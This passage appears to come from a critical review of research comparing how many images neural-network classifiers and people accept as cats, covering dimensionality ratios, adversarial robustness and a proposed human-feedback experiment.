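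Larger changes to the photographs might raise the human ratio. Under the same assumptions, replacing half of each photograph with static, while leaving enough of the animal for a viewer to name it, gives a ratio of about 54. With static over three quarters of the picture, the ratio reaches about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. Few people could name what was left in a picture only 32 pixels wide, but many could in a large photograph. Drawings, silhouettes and cats in unnatural colours would add further directions. The human figure therefore depends on which acceptable images the researcher includes.

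An ordinary network confidently accepts most photographs of cats, so sampling the images it accepts by collecting photographs would also give a ratio of about 10. Part of the difference between 3,060 and 10 therefore comes from sampling one set by searching from noise and the other by collecting photographs.

The claim about numbers of images is better supported. People who look at the ordinary network's samples see static, so the network accepts a vast range of images that people reject. The exponential mismatch in the title is possible even if the set of images people accept spans every dimension. If one set is half as wide as another in each of 3,072 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

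The evidence gives less support to the conclusion that networks can't become robust until their accepted sets have as few dimensions as human concepts. One of the 18 networks kept 43% robust accuracy even though its sets had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. In the ellipsoid model, lowering the dimension from 250 to 10 raises the squared distance only from 470 to 510, so the remaining difference in dimension between networks and people would explain little of the networks' remaining weakness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension directly, so training one to do that would be a better test.

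Researchers could estimate the human set from people's answers instead of from photographs. They could start with recognisable pictures, change them step by step in many directions, including towards static, and let people mark, with no time limit, where the object disappears. Applying the same steps to a network at its usual level of confidence would allow a fair comparison. Testing thousands of directions on people would take too long, so researchers would have to choose the directions carefully. *MAME* (2026) describes a search for metamers that adapts its images to human feedback, which could make that choice more efficient.
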